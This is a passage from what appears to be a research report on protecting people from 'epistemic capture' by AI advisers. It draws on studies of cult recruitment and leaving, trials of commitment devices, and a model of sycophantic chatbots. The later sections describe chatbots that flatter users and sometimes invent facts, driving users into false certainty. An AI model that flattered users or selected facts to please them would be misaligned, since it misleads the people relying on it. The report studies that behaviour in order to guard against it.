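Suppose that 960 of the 1,000 guests each have a 1% chance of becoming long-term members, and the other 40 each have a 75% chance. About 10 of the larger group and 30 of the smaller one will stay, or about 4% overall. A warning that reached those 40 people could prevent most of the long memberships. If every guest instead had a 4% chance, about as many would stay, but nobody could have known whom to warn.

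The harm can also be severe when the rate is low, because it depends on what the group asks of those who stay. Some long-term members like the life and lose little by it. But a group that persuades 40 people to give up their degrees, savings and families may do more damage than one that draws 400 to a weekly prayer meeting.

The low rate of joining also limits how much inconvenience a safeguard can reasonably impose on everybody. Telling all 1,000 guests who is running the weekend would inconvenience them very little, but making them all wait a month and consult a relative before attending would be a nuisance to at least 900 people who were never going to join. The same delay is easier to defend if it applies only to a large step that few guests will consider, such as resigning from a job.

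### How joiners differed from people who walked away

Barker compared the joiners with guests who did not join, and both groups with people of similar age and background who had nothing to do with the Church. Barker describes the joiners as disproportionately white, middle-class and idealistic, and often looking for a religious answer to the world's problems. They did not turn out to be weak or unusually suggestible.

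Sexton also reports the book's finding that members' happiness and self-confidence had tended to dip later in life than is usual. When Barker asked what their ideals had been when they met the Church, the answer that best separated members from everyone else was "'Something' but did not know what". Still, British members had more in common with the British comparison group than with American or European members.

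The dip suggests that people may be easier to recruit during a transition, such as the months after leaving home or finishing a degree. But most people go through such periods without joining anything. In her 1986 review, Barker mentions a study that attributed joining to the search for a family, security, adventure or attention, and to rebellion, idealism and dead-end jobs. She remarks that someone who read enough of these explanations might wonder why not all young adults were members.

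A study that questions only people who joined a group can't show how they differed from people who didn't join. For example, Rousselet and colleagues studied the factors in joining and leaving in 2017 by questioning former members. If half of a sample like theirs had been depressed before joining, that would suggest depression was a risk factor only if it was less common among people the groups had approached who did not join.

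The evidence about relationships is somewhat better. John Lofland and Rodney Stark, who observed some of the Church's first American converts in the early 1960s, concluded that people joined when their bonds with members became stronger than their ties to anyone outside. But they could not test this idea properly because they gathered too little information about people who spent time with the group and never joined.

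Some of Galanter's 104 workshop guests stayed for much of the series and then declined to join. They felt about as close to the group as the joiners did but had stronger ties to people outside it. This is the most direct evidence that outside ties help people refuse, but it is weak. If about a tenth of the guests joined, as in London, there were only about ten joiners, and a few different answers could have changed the result.

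Barker found that members often came from happy families, and she thought that some had joined because of their upbringing rather than in spite of it. Parents who raise a child to be idealistic may make a movement that promises to save the world more attractive. Strong ties outside the group are a separate factor from a happy childhood. When someone is deciding whether to go on to a second workshop, a friend they will see on Monday may matter more than how their parents treated them at the age of ten.

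Friends and relatives can also recruit people. *Impact of high-control groups revealed* (Parliament of Victoria, Australia, 2025) reports the results of a parliamentary committee's anonymous questionnaire about high-demand groups. Of the 317 respondents, 38% had become involved through a friend or family member, and another 11% said it had happened during a time of personal hardship. A person choosing an outside contact should therefore check that the contact has no stake in the group. The 38% does not show that having a friend in the group makes joining more likely, because people also find churches, choirs and jobs through friends.

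Recruiters for several groups concealed who they were. Sexton reports that in Barker's research, 18% of American members said they learned only after joining that they were in Moon's church. The New York Review of Books retells the story of a recruit named Chris, who became a full-time member barely six weeks after his first dinner with the group. By then the group had let him know that its messiah was a Korean businessman. He was soon selling flowers in Berkeley and telling buyers the money was for deprived children.

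The 18% figure is an imperfect measure of what deception achieved. Barker asked members, so it leaves out people who discovered the truth and left. It suggests that most American members knew whose church it was when they joined, and that disclosing the name earlier would not have stopped them. But they might still have lacked other important facts, such as how many hours a week they would spend selling flowers. No study compared guests who knew who was behind a workshop with similar guests who did not.

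### Why some members stay

After someone joins, the group can change the relationships that might have helped them refuse. *In God's Name* gives the example of a woman Barker calls Amy, whom she had known for ten years when she wrote it. Amy went to prison for her part in an attempted hijacking. She had found her movement through an advertisement for yoga classes and knew nothing of its guru when she joined. She was trying to get away from an overbearing father, and she liked the movement's schools for orphans and its disaster relief.

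The movement then required her to detach herself from her family and former friends, and she came to believe she had nowhere else to turn. She was also lonely inside the movement, where the leaders were liable to send two members to different parts of the world if they became too close. The few times she expressed a doubt, the leaders told her to stop intellectualising and meditate more. Because everyone around her appeared to agree, she found it increasingly hard to question what the leader said.

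To explain the effect of such agreement, Barker cites experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch. A roomful of students had been told to give the same wrong answer about which of several lines was the longest. A significant number of the students who didn't know this then gave the wrong answer too, but they were far more likely to choose the right line if just one other person did. Asch studied strangers who looked at lines for a few minutes, while Amy had lived in her movement for much longer. But his is one of the few results in this literature in which a researcher added an ally and observed the difference. It suggests that one dissenting friend can help a great deal, even if badly outnumbered.

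People who grow up in a group may have no earlier life to return to. In the Victorian questionnaire, 22% of respondents had been born into their group. Religion Watch's *Steeper costs in exiting new religious movements for second-generation* (2016) summarises interviews by Nicole Shoenberger and Chris Grayburn with former members who had been born into their groups. Many had delayed leaving because it would mean a break with their parents. Many also thought they had more trouble than others finding work, dating and going to college. One Victorian respondent said her group discouraged girls from higher education. She worked in the family business instead of going to university, and after her divorce she could get only minimum-wage jobs.

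Barker found that the vast majority of the first children born into the Unification Church had left it within about 25 years, though these accounts might suggest that few people born into a group leave. Leaving can be common and still be very hard for each person, which is why Benjamin Zablocki argued for measuring exit costs separately from turnover. An education, some money and a friend outside the group could plausibly make leaving easier. A child cannot arrange any of these in advance, so a parent, a school or the state would have to.

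### Leaving with and without a deprogrammer

The sociologist Stuart Wright compared 45 people who had voluntarily left the Unification Church, the Hare Krishna movement or the Children of God with 45 who had stayed. Some of the leavers said that before their departure they had spent time away from the group's constant company, or had formed a close bond, not controlled by the leaders, with one other person. Others said they had stopped believing that the movement would change the world, felt that it no longer met their emotional needs, or had seen leaders break their own rules.

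The first two fit what Barker says about Amy's movement, whose leaders separated members who became too close. In a private relationship, people can say what they really think. But the former members Wright studied explained their decisions afterwards, and people who already have doubts may look for reasons to spend time away. Outside contact could lead people to leave, result from their wanting to leave, or both.

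Families who did not want to wait sometimes hired deprogrammers. In 1982 Langone surveyed parents about deprogramming through a newsletter for people worried about high-demand groups, and 94 of the roughly 1,500 parents who received it replied. Of their children, 62 had been forcibly deprogrammed, which took 8.5 days on average. Afterwards 23 of the 62 (37%) went back to their groups, and six of those later left by choice. Smaller tallies from the same period gave similar results. In Montreal, 8 of 23 people returned to their groups after deprogramming.

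Deprogramming's 63% success rate may be little higher than the share of the same people who would have left anyway. In Barker's study, about 100 of every 1,000 people joined, and about 60 of those 100 left within two years, if Sexton's figure of 4% remaining is correct. If parents had hired deprogrammers for all 100 and 63 had left, only three more people would have been out after two years.

This calculation is unfair to deprogramming in that it ignores how soon people leave. A student who leaves after a month instead of 20 months might be able to save her degree. The calculation may also compare different kinds of people. Barker followed new recruits, many of whom leave early, while the people whom families abducted may have been members for longer and less likely to leave on their own. Langone noted the opposite possibility, that some deprogrammers caught members who were about to leave.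 Only a comparison of similar members over the same period would show what deprogramming added.

Deprogramming also did harm that its success rate doesn't measure. Barker found that people who returned to their movement after an abduction were frequently more fanatical than before, and much less likely to keep up a relationship with parents they no longer trusted. In Langone's survey, only seven of the 54 parents who answered the question thought that deprogramming had done more harm than leaving their child in the group would have. But the parents were judging their own decision, and Langone did not ask the children. The parents who thought it harmful mostly described a serious decline in their relationship with their child. For a member with few other ties outside the group, that meant losing one of the people most likely to help them leave later.

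The parents in Langone's study also explained why other children had left without being forced. Some had noticed deceptions or broken promises, some were tired of menial work, and some had rebelled against pressure from other members. A few came home after a failed deprogramming because their parents' desperation had moved them. Parents can only guess at these reasons, but nearly all involve a member noticing something for themselves.

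People who left by themselves also described their time in the group less critically than deprogrammed people did. About two-thirds of Wright's leavers said they were wiser for the experience, and 9% said the group had duped or brainwashed them. Deprogrammed people may have been more critical because deprogrammers taught them to see themselves as victims of brainwashing, or because families turned to force in the worst cases. The studies cannot separate these explanations because members were not chosen for deprogramming at random.

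Researchers have got different answers about how most people leave, depending on whom they asked. Langone compares two surveys of former members found through personal networks. In the first, which Conway, Siegelman and Coggins published in 1986, about 70% of 426 respondents had been deprogrammed, and 44% came from the Unification Church. In Langone's own survey, published in 1992, 13% had been deprogrammed, 60% had left without any intervention, and 9% had been expelled by their groups.

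The people in the first survey had closer ties to parents' organisations, which had often put families in touch with deprogrammers. Langone thinks this shaped what many critics believed in the 1970s and 1980s. These critics kept meeting young people who had been recruited by the Unification Church and then deprogrammed, and assumed they were typical. The critics' views became more nuanced as people from many other groups, who had simply walked out, began to contact them.

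### What the Victorian testimony can and cannot show

The Victorian inquiry asked about a much wider range of groups than Barker studied and more recent experiences. Besides the 317 responses to its questionnaire, the committee received 291 written submissions and held eight days of hearings. Parliament of Victoria's *Coercion and harm in high-control groups* (2026) arranges the testimony by type of experience. Recruiters worked through trusted networks, romantic relationships, youth activities, online courses and front organisations, and some revealed a group's real demands only gradually. Members described controls including limits on outside friendships, reports by other members, and retaliation against people who left.

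Testimony from former members is good evidence that a practice occurs. If a former member describes how a group cut her off from her sister, someone thinking about safeguards can ask what might have kept the two in touch. Testimony also helps researchers find practices they have not thought to count. Many participants had never told their story officially before.

The committee's questionnaire cannot show how common harm is in high-demand groups, because people chose whether to respond, and those whom a group had hurt had more reason to. Of the respondents, 94% reported psychological harm, a category that included indoctrination, isolation and pressure to remain, and 52% reported physical harm. Suppose that 10,000 people in Victoria had been in such groups and 1,000 of them had suffered psychological harm. If 30% of those 1,000 responded, but only 0.2% of the other 9,000 did, the committee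 would have received 318 responses, 94% of them reporting psychological harm. It could have received almost the same responses if 9,000 people had suffered psychological harm and about 3% of them had responded, along with 2% of the rest.

The percentages are therefore consistent with a true rate of 10% or 90%. They also cannot show which members a group harms most, or whether a friend outside would have helped, because they include hardly anyone who left unharmed to compare with. The committee says that the full extent of these groups in Victoria is impossible to know, and that it heard too little from First Nations people and from people of other cultural and linguistic backgrounds. Others may have kept silent because they were still members or were afraid of the group.

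### Which protections researchers observed

Strong ties outside the group are the protective factor with the most direct support. Galanter observed them among people who declined to join, and the leavers in Wright's study described contact with the outside before they left. Neither study shows that the ties themselves protected people. People who keep up friendships may also be more sceptical, or less unhappy, than people who let them lapse. Someone already drawn to a group may stop calling friends before joining, in which case weak ties would be an early sign of joining rather than a reason for it.

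Members of the Church could not easily discuss doubts with outsiders, whom they regarded as satanic, or with each other, since a fellow member might feel bound to report them. Barker lived among them in the Church's centres but was known not to be a member, and she found that they could talk to her in ways they could hardly talk to anyone else. She also often helped parents and children start speaking again, because she understood something of both sides and had no emotional stake in the outcome. These are her own impressions, and she did not count how many of the members she talked to later left. They suggest that an outside contact should be able to listen to a doubt without treating it as a victory.

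These studies give only indirect support for early disclosure, for a delay before large commitments, and for keeping a job, savings and somewhere to live. Some recruits did not know who they were joining, many joiners lost interest within two years, and people who lacked work or education outside the group describe leaving as difficult. But none of the studies compared people who had one of these protections with similar people who did not.

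None of these studies randomly assigned a safeguard. Researchers could have offered a random half of the guests at a first workshop a private telephone call with a friend before they decided whether to attend a second, then counted the members in each half two years later. At London's rate of 4%, 1,000 guests would produce about 20 members among the 500 without the call and, if the call halved long-term membership, about 10 among the 500 with it. A difference of that size could still be due to chance, so the study would have needed more guests.

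Such a trial would also have tested something different from what Galanter and Wright observed. Their subjects had friends whom they already saw and cared about, whereas someone who names an outside contact in advance may choose a close friend or a cousin they speak to twice a year. The studies give some reason to think that the friend would help, but no evidence about whether an agreement to call the cousin would.

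## Trials of precommitment, delay and outside support in other fields

Economists have tested commitment devices with savers and smokers in randomised trials, which research on high-demand groups lacks. The evidence on gamblers, psychiatric patients, phone users and shoppers is weaker. For each device, it matters who chooses it, who enforces it and how people get out of it, because a commitment that looks strict may be easy to escape.

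### Locked savings accounts

In 2003 a rural bank in the southern Philippines began offering a savings account that customers could not draw on until they reached a date or sum they had chosen. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested the account on 1,777 current and former customers, randomly divided into three groups. Marketers visited one group to offer the account and another to encourage saving in ordinary accounts, while the third group received no visit. Of the 710 people offered the account, 202 (28%) opened one.

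The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so customers gained only the restriction on withdrawals. The bank released money early only to customers who could prove a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, and nobody asked for early release in the first six months. The bank also sold a locked money box that could be broken open, and kept the key. Most of the account holders bought one.

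A year later, people assigned to the offer had increased their savings by 411 pesos (about $8) more than the group left alone, a difference equal to about 80% of what they had held at the start. The estimate is imprecise, and the average difference from the group that received only encouragement could easily be due to chance. The account looks better when measured by the share of people who raised their savings by more than a fifth, which a few large savers cannot distort. That share was 6.4 percentage points higher among people assigned to the offer than in the encouraged group.

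Half of the accounts never received another deposit after the opening 100 pesos. The lock prevented withdrawals but did nothing to encourage deposits. Still, few people seem to have regretted the lock. By the end of the year, 110 accounts had reached their chosen date, and the owners of 109 left the money in.

### Deposits that smokers lose if they fail to quit

The same bank later offered smokers a contract. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested it in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* on 2,000 people whom marketers had approached in the street. Smokers who signed deposited at least 50 pesos and could add more over six months, but could not withdraw any. At the end, the bank tested their urine for nicotine, returned the money to those who passed, and gave the other deposits to charity.

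Of the 781 smokers offered the contract, 83 (11%) signed it. About 12% signed up when a bank employee visited weekly to collect deposits, and 4% when smokers had to go to a branch. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of the money at stake from that of the weekly visits.

The most informative result is from a surprise urine test at 12 months, when smokers no longer had money at stake. Those offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the comparison group, in which 9% to 15% passed. The ranges reflect different assumptions about people whom the bank could not test. Karlan and Zinman disclosed roles at stickK.com, a company that offers such contracts online.

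A third group was offered pocket-sized pictures of smoking's effects, such as a blackened lung. More than 99% accepted a card, a much higher share than accepted the deposit. After a year, though, only about 6% were using the card to avoid smoking, and the researchers found no significant effect.

### Effects on everyone offered a device and on those who accept it

The 3.4 to 5.7 points are an average over all 781 smokers offered the contract, including the 698 who refused it. Comparing only the signers with everybody else would be misleading, because some signers would have quit anyway. Before the offer, 29% of them said they wanted to stop smoking immediately, against 16% of those who refused. Comparing everyone offered the contract with everyone not offered it avoids this problem, because chance alone decided who received the offer.

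Researchers can then estimate the effect on people who accepted:

$$\text{effect on accepters} = \frac{\text{average effect on everyone assigned the offer}}{\text{share of them who accepted}}$$

In the savings trial, the researchers assigned 842 people to the offer, including some who never received it, and 202 (24%) opened an account. Dividing 411 pesos by 0.24 gives about 1,715 pesos for each person who opened one. This assumes that the offer had no effect on people who turned it down.

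That assumption looks doubtful in the smoking trial. Dividing 3.4 points by the 10.6% who signed gives an effect of about 32 points on signers. But only 21 of the 83 signers, or 25%, passed the test at 12 months, so the contract cannot have raised their success rate by more than 25 points, even if none of them would have quit without it. Either the offer prompted some people to quit without signing, or chance made the estimate too high. Giné and colleagues acknowledge that the offer may have affected people who refused it. They also warn against applying the signers' result to all smokers, since the 11% who signed may be the only ones the contract could help.

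The same caution applies to any optional protection in a chatbot. Suppose 10% of users switch on a setting that delays large decisions, and it prevents half of the rash resignations among them. The setting would prevent 5% of rash resignations overall if those users are typical, and fewer if they are unusually careful and seldom resign rashly.

### When people choose their own penalty

Anyone who designs a commitment has to guess how strong the later temptation will be. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2015) studied these guesses at another Philippine bank. Half of 913 people in low-income areas were offered an account that required regular deposits and charged a penalty, set in advance by the saver, for missing any. About 27% of those offered it accepted. At their goal date, the whole group offered the account, including those who declined, had an average of 585 pesos more in the bank than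 the comparison group. This was about four times the gain from an account that only restricted withdrawals.

But 55% of the people who opened the account broke its terms and paid a penalty of about a day's wage. Four in five savers had chosen the smallest penalty the bank allowed. Almost everybody either stopped depositing immediately or completed the whole plan, so John doubts that sudden misfortune explains the failures. People who best understood their own inconsistency were less likely to sign up, and less likely to fail if they did. Those who understood it only partly tended to choose a commitment too weak to keep them saving.

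In the smoking trial, too, 54 of the 83 signers failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. The average result can therefore be good even when most participants break their promise and pay a penalty. Someone choosing protections against an AI adviser could make the same mistake, because they would have to estimate its influence before experiencing it. A friend or a company could suggest a minimum strength for the protections, but a financial penalty seems a poor choice when the person may be about to lose money anyway.

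### Gambling bans and psychiatric directives

Gamblers who exclude themselves ask a casino or betting site to turn them away. Missouri's programme, which began in 1996, originally offered only lifetime bans from the state's casinos, and people who came back risked a trespassing charge. Sarah Nelson and colleagues interviewed 113 people four to ten years after they enrolled. Most had cut down their gambling. Half of those who tried to enter a Missouri casino again got in, so the researchers thought that the act of enrolling had helped more than the enforcement. The study had no comparison group. People often enrol after their worst losses, and some would have cut down without a ban.

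Britain's online scheme, GAMSTOP, is harder to undo. Gamblers choose a period of six months, one year or five years and cannot cancel early. Every licensed site has to refuse them until the period ends. The ban then continues until they ask to lift it and wait another 24 hours. A determined gambler can still use an unlicensed site abroad, just as someone who has limited one AI adviser can open another.

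Psychiatric self-binding directives are a closer parallel to safeguards against epistemic capture, because the people who write them expect their judgement to change as well as their desires. While she is well, a woman with bipolar disorder might write that three nights without sleep and a spending spree mean she is becoming manic, and ask her doctors to treat her at that point even if she objects. Dutch law has recognised such directives since 2008, and a court must authorise treatment under them. In a British survey of 565 people with bipolar disorder, analysed by Tania Gergel and colleagues, 82% endorsed the idea. Most of them explained that their thinking became distorted when they were ill.

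Hardly any trials have tested whether binding directives improve outcomes. The closest ones tested joint crisis plans, which are non-binding agreements between patients and clinicians about future treatment. In a trial by Claire Henderson and colleagues with 160 patients in England, 13% of those with a plan later had compulsory admission or treatment, compared with 27% of those without one. Graham Thornicroft and colleagues repeated the test with 569 patients and found rates of 18% with a plan and 20% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

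These patients also have an advantage over someone consulting an AI adviser, because they have usually been ill before and they and their families know the warning signs. A person who has never experienced capture has to rely on signs drawn from other people's cases.

### Limits on phones and apps

On a phone, the person who sets a limit can usually remove it. Apple's Screen Time shows a warning when time is up, but the user can tap a button to ignore it. Stricter programs such as Freedom block websites with no override, but the user can pick up another device. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) reviews several tools that fall between these extremes. One made people type a string of random digits before they could open a distracting app. Another locked them out of their phones for longer and longer periods after they exceeded a time goal. Stricter tools generally reduce use more,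 but they also frustrate people into abandoning them. Users of a system called HabitLab tended to start with difficult restrictions and drift towards easier ones, while still hoping to return to the difficult ones.

Lukoff and colleagues then tested a limit that users could switch off. For three weeks, 46 people who wanted to change how they used YouTube watched videos through a special app. One version opened on recommendations and played the next video automatically, while another opened on a search bar and hid recommendations. In the last week, participants could switch between the two. Each week they rated how much in control they felt, from 1 to 7. The median was 4.1 with recommendations, 5.0 with search and 5.4 with the switch, though the difference between the last two could be due to chance.

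Although people felt in control in the search version, they watched a median of 145 minutes a week in it, compared with 117 in the version built around recommendations. Several still felt they had spent the time better with search, because they had looked for something and found it. The researchers suspect that the switch worked by keeping temptations out of sight at the start, since it did not penalize anyone for changing their mind.

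The design favoured the switch in two ways. Participants always tried it last, after they had learned both versions, and the researchers had made the recommendations version worse by adding "viral" to every search. The study suggests that a good starting screen can help people act on an intention they still hold. It gives little reason to expect a switch to protect someone whose intention has changed, because that person would flip it.

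### The right to cancel and the automatic wait

Consumer law has used cooling-off periods since the 1960s, mostly to protect people from door-to-door sellers. In the usual American version, the buyer signs at once and has three days to cancel. The legislature creates this right, but only the buyer can exercise it.

Very few buyers use their right to cancel a purchase during a cooling-off period. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, surveyed businesses that had to offer this right. Among sellers who gave only a written notice, 53% said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told buyers about the right in person. Writers often cite the survey as showing that about 1% of customers cancel, but that figure is based on sellers' reports, not a count of contracts. In a 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers, none of those who had recently bought from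 a direct seller had used the right. Executives surveyed that year estimated that customers cancelled 0.3% of contracts within three days.

Low use does not prove the right worthless, as most of those buyers in 1981 were satisfied. Sovern suggests in Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024) that sellers may also offer better deals because they know buyers can back out. When the Federal Trade Commission considered its own rule in the early 1970s, officials from several states told it that complaints had fallen sharply after their states introduced a cooling-off period. But a Michigan consumer council found that only seven of the 68 people who complained to it about door-to-door sales had tried to cancel in time. If hardly anyone cancels, sellers have little reason to behave better. Atwell argues in *Cooling off periods in franchise contracts*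 (2015) that the rules have survived because policy advisers changed the justification for them, not because the rules worked.

One problem is that the cooling-off period can end too soon. About 82% of the buyers in the 1981 survey had not received their purchase when the three days ran out, so they had learned nothing new about it. Another problem is that the buyer has to act. Some dissatisfied buyers said that complaining was too much trouble, and 27% had not wanted to offend the salesperson. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* describes research in which people offered a cooling-off period did not change their minds even when they thought the alternative was better. About 30% responded only when the seller asked them whether they still wanted to opt in.

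An automatic wait works differently because it applies even to people who do nothing. In 1968, the US House of Representatives passed an amendment that would have required lenders to disclose their terms three days before making a loan secured on someone's home, giving borrowers three days to think before they owed anything. House and Senate negotiators replaced this with a right to cancel for three days after signing, and their report gave no reason for the change.

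The best evidence that automatic waits can work comes from gun sales. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin compared American states as they adopted or dropped waiting periods between 1970 and 2014. They estimated that a delay of a few days reduced gun homicides by about 17%. The states did not adopt these laws at random, so other changes may explain part of the fall. Waits may also work less well for AI advice, because a gun buyer's anger may pass in three days, whereas someone who keeps consulting the same AI adviser may become more certain.

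In the earlier example, the woman with the bicycle plan might ask her bank either for a right to reverse a large transfer within 30 days or for a 30-day hold before it goes through. If she is sure of the plan, she will not use the right to reverse, but the hold will apply anyway. The hold would be stronger if the bank then cancelled the transfer unless she confirmed it. The delay leaves time for someone to give her outside information, but if she discusses the plan only with the chatbot during those 30 days, she will probably confirm.

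### One dissenter against a unanimous group

Solomon Asch's line-judging experiments, which Barker cites to explain why Amy found it hard to question her leader, also measured how much a single dissenter can help. People judging alone almost never made a mistake, but participants facing a unanimous majority gave the wrong answer about a third of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, the error rate fell to between 5% and 10%. Participants also conformed less when the dissenter gave a different wrong answer, so part of the benefit came from seeing someone disagree.

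Asch also withdrew the ally's support partway through. When the ally joined the majority, participants began conforming almost as often as if they had never had one. When the ally left the room with an excuse, they made more mistakes than before but kept some of their independence. For anyone choosing an outside contact, this suggests that losing touch with a sceptical sister may do less damage than having her adopt the chatbot's view.

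Stanley Milgram found a similar effect on people's actions. In his best-known experiment, 65% of participants obeyed instructions to give what they believed were severe electric shocks, up to the highest voltage. When two people posing as participants refused to go on, only 10% of participants continued to the highest voltage.

These results give limited support for having an outside contact. Asch's participants could see the lines, and many knew the right answer when they gave the wrong one. The ally made it easier to state what they already believed. Someone who has come to believe an AI adviser may have no private doubt for a contact to encourage, and the adviser may have answered the contact's objection before the contact raises it. The ally was also in the room when the participant had to answer, whereas a friend who calls once a month may hear about a resignation after it has happened.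 The outside ties that seemed to help people refuse high-demand groups were likewise close ones. Finally, an AI adviser is a single source, so its pressure may have little to do with being outnumbered.

### What the successful devices have in common

| Device | Who sets the terms | Who enforces them | Ways out | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked savings | Saver | Bank | Proof of an emergency or a move | 411 pesos more per person assigned the offer |
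| Smoking deposit | Smoker chooses the stake | Bank, by urine test | Lose the deposit | 3.4 to 5.7 points more passed a test after a year |
| Savings plan with a penalty | Saver | Bank | Pay the penalty | 585 pesos more per person offered; 55% of accepters defaulted |
| Gambling ban | Gambler, from fixed periods | Casinos and betting sites | Slip past staff or use unlicensed sites | Less gambling reported, with no comparison group |
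| Psychiatric directive | Patient, while well | Doctors and courts | Change it while well | Hardly any trial evidence |
| App limit | User | Software | Override it or use another device | Stricter limits reduce use, but people abandon them |
| Right to cancel | Legislature | Buyer must act | Let the time run out | Few buyers cancel |
| Automatic wait for guns | Legislature | Seller | Buy from someone the law doesn't cover | About 17% fewer gun homicides |

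The devices with the best evidence depended on facts that an outsider could check, such as a date, a bank balance or a urine test, so nobody had to judge whether the person was thinking clearly. Someone other than the person bound held the key or collected the money, and the protection stayed in place if the person did nothing. The savings account allowed withdrawals in an emergency, but customers needed a document to make one. Reminders did worse, as did rights that people had to remember to use. Even among the offers with a measurable benefit, only 11% to 28% of people accepted.

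A serious gap in this evidence is that, except for the psychiatric directives, the devices deal with temptation or pressure, and the person usually still agrees with the original goal. A smoker who lights a cigarette in the fourth month generally knows he is breaking his promise and may wish he weren't. A captured person may sincerely think the promise was a mistake, made before she understood the subject. A bank hold would still delay her transfer, because it does not depend on her agreement. But she could stop taking her sister's calls, turn off the chatbot's reminders and let every other protection lapse when its term ended, all while thinking she was being reasonable.

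## What formal models and philosophy say about rules fixed in advance

Clear thinking may not be enough to escape epistemic capture, which is a reason to fix rules in advance rather than simply resolve to reason well. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who drew every inference correctly from their assumptions. Some of these users still became almost certain of something false.

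### A flattering chatbot and a user who reasons perfectly

In the paper's example, a user wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulation they are safe, but she starts out giving each answer a 50% probability. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
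2. The bot privately draws two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it, as news of one child's severe reaction would.
3. The bot chooses what to tell her. An impartial bot reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic bot reports whatever will most increase her confidence in the opinion she just stated, even if it has to invent it.
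4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, which multiplies her odds by how much likelier the report would be if one answer were true than if the other were:

$$\frac{P(\text{false view}\mid\text{report})}{P(\text{true view}\mid\text{report})}=\frac{P(\text{report}\mid\text{false view})}{P(\text{report}\mid\text{true view})}\times\frac{P(\text{false view})}{P(\text{true view})}$$

The bot's instructions favour neither answer. Chandra and colleagues varied how often the bot flattered the user, from never to always, and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They classed a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user became at least 99% confident of the false answer. They then tried two remedies, limiting the bot to true facts and telling the user that the bot might be flattering her.

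| | User assumes the bot is impartial | User suspects flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Bot may invent facts | Spirals increase with flattery, up to half of all conversations | Far fewer spirals, but more than with an impartial bot when it flatters 10% to 50% of the time |
| Bot reports only true facts | Fewer spirals than with invention, but more than with an impartial bot even at 10% flattery | Fewer than for the unsuspecting user, but more than with an impartial bot from 20% flattery upwards |

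A bot that always flatters and can invent facts gives the user no information about vaccines, so she ends up certain of whichever opinion she voiced first. Unsuspecting users spiralled less often when the researchers had the bot invent facts at random than when it flattered them, so invention was not the whole problem.

The suspicious user estimates both whether vaccines are safe and how often the bot flatters her. If it flatters her and makes things up most of the time, she notices and stops learning from it. She then avoids the false belief but stays about 50% sure that vaccines are safe, because she has nobody else to ask. With both remedies in place, a bot that flattered her using only true statements misled her more often than one that made things up, probably because selected facts leave fewer signs of flattery. The paper cites an estimate that leading models as of 2025 gave sycophantic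 replies 50% to 70% of the time.

Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist. That is too strong as a general claim. Someone who ignores chatbots cannot spiral, the paper reports fewer spirals when users start with more confidence in the truth, and real people can also ask a friend. The result applies to people who learn about a question only from the bot, a situation that a rule fixed in advance could prevent.

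### How much outside information would be enough

The calculations in this subsection are this report's own, not results from the paper. They use the paper's values and assume that the bot always flatters but never invents facts, that the user takes every fact at face value, and that the facts are independent and equally strong.

If she voices the false view, the bot can support it unless both of its facts point to the truth. The chance that at least one fact supports her is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%, compared with 40% from an impartial source. Each supporting fact multiplies her odds on the false view by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each contrary fact divides them by 1.5. If she starts at even odds and receives 12 more supporting facts than contrary ones, her odds rise to about 130 to 1, which puts her confidence above 99%. If she keeps voicing the false view, supporting facts outnumber contrary ones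 by an average of 0.28 per round, so she needs about 43 rounds to reach that level.

An undecided user voices each view half the time. When she voices the true view, the bot gives her a fact against it only if both facts point that way, which happens 16% of the time. When she voices the false view, she gets a fact against the true one 64% of the time. The average is 40%, the same as from an impartial source, so at first she tends towards the truth. But once she is more than 71% confident of the false view, the bot's choices tend to make her more confident of it. Three more facts for the false view than against it, which can easily happen by chance, take her to 77%.

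Now suppose that before the first conversation she commits to getting a fixed share *s* of her facts from an impartial source. Even if she always voices the false view, she stops drifting towards it when

$$0.40s+0.64(1-s)<0.50,\quad\text{so}\quad s>\tfrac{7}{12}\approx 58\%$$

| Share of facts from an impartial source | Facts favouring the false view, if she always voices it | Average number of facts before she reaches 99% | Confidence at which an undecided user starts drifting to the false view |
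|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 43 | 71% |
| 25% | 58% | 75 | 78% |
| 50% | 52% | 300 | 92% |
| 58% | 50% | No drift either way | None short of certainty |
| 80% | 45% | Drifts towards the truth | None |

A share below 58% still slows the drift and helps an undecided user withstand more bad luck, which favours starting early. Even at the 58% threshold, chance alone would take about 23% of users past 99% within 100 facts.

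The least realistic assumption is that all facts get equal weight. The woman with the bicycle plan, for example, found the chatbot more convincing than her sister. If she gave outside facts only half the weight of the chatbot's, she would need about 74% of her facts from outside. A second chatbot might not count as an outside source, since developers could have trained it to please her in the same way.

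Based on these numbers, a monthly talk with her sister probably can't supply enough facts to offset the chatbot, since one talk against 30 evenings provides only about 3% of the total. To cancel a month of nightly flattery, the sister would need evidence about 30 times more likely if the plan were bad than if it were good. A count of paying customers might be that strong, though an opinion rarely is.

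### Cheap talk, friction and restoring old beliefs

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Playing games with knowledge*, look at the conversation from the chatbot's side. Two people each tell it that they think a neighbour is watching them. One wants to find out whether it is true, while the other has made up his mind and wants agreement. Economists call such messages cheap talk because people can send them without giving anything up. Since the two messages are the same, the chatbot cannot tell the senders apart, and a sycophantic chatbot agrees with both.

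The proposed remedy is friction, meaning resistance that takes effort to deal with. The paper assumes that a conversation is worth *v* to either person, and that friction of strength *F* costs the truth-seeker 0.2*F* and the approval-seeker 0.8*F*. Friction separates them if

$$v-0.8F<0<v-0.2F$$

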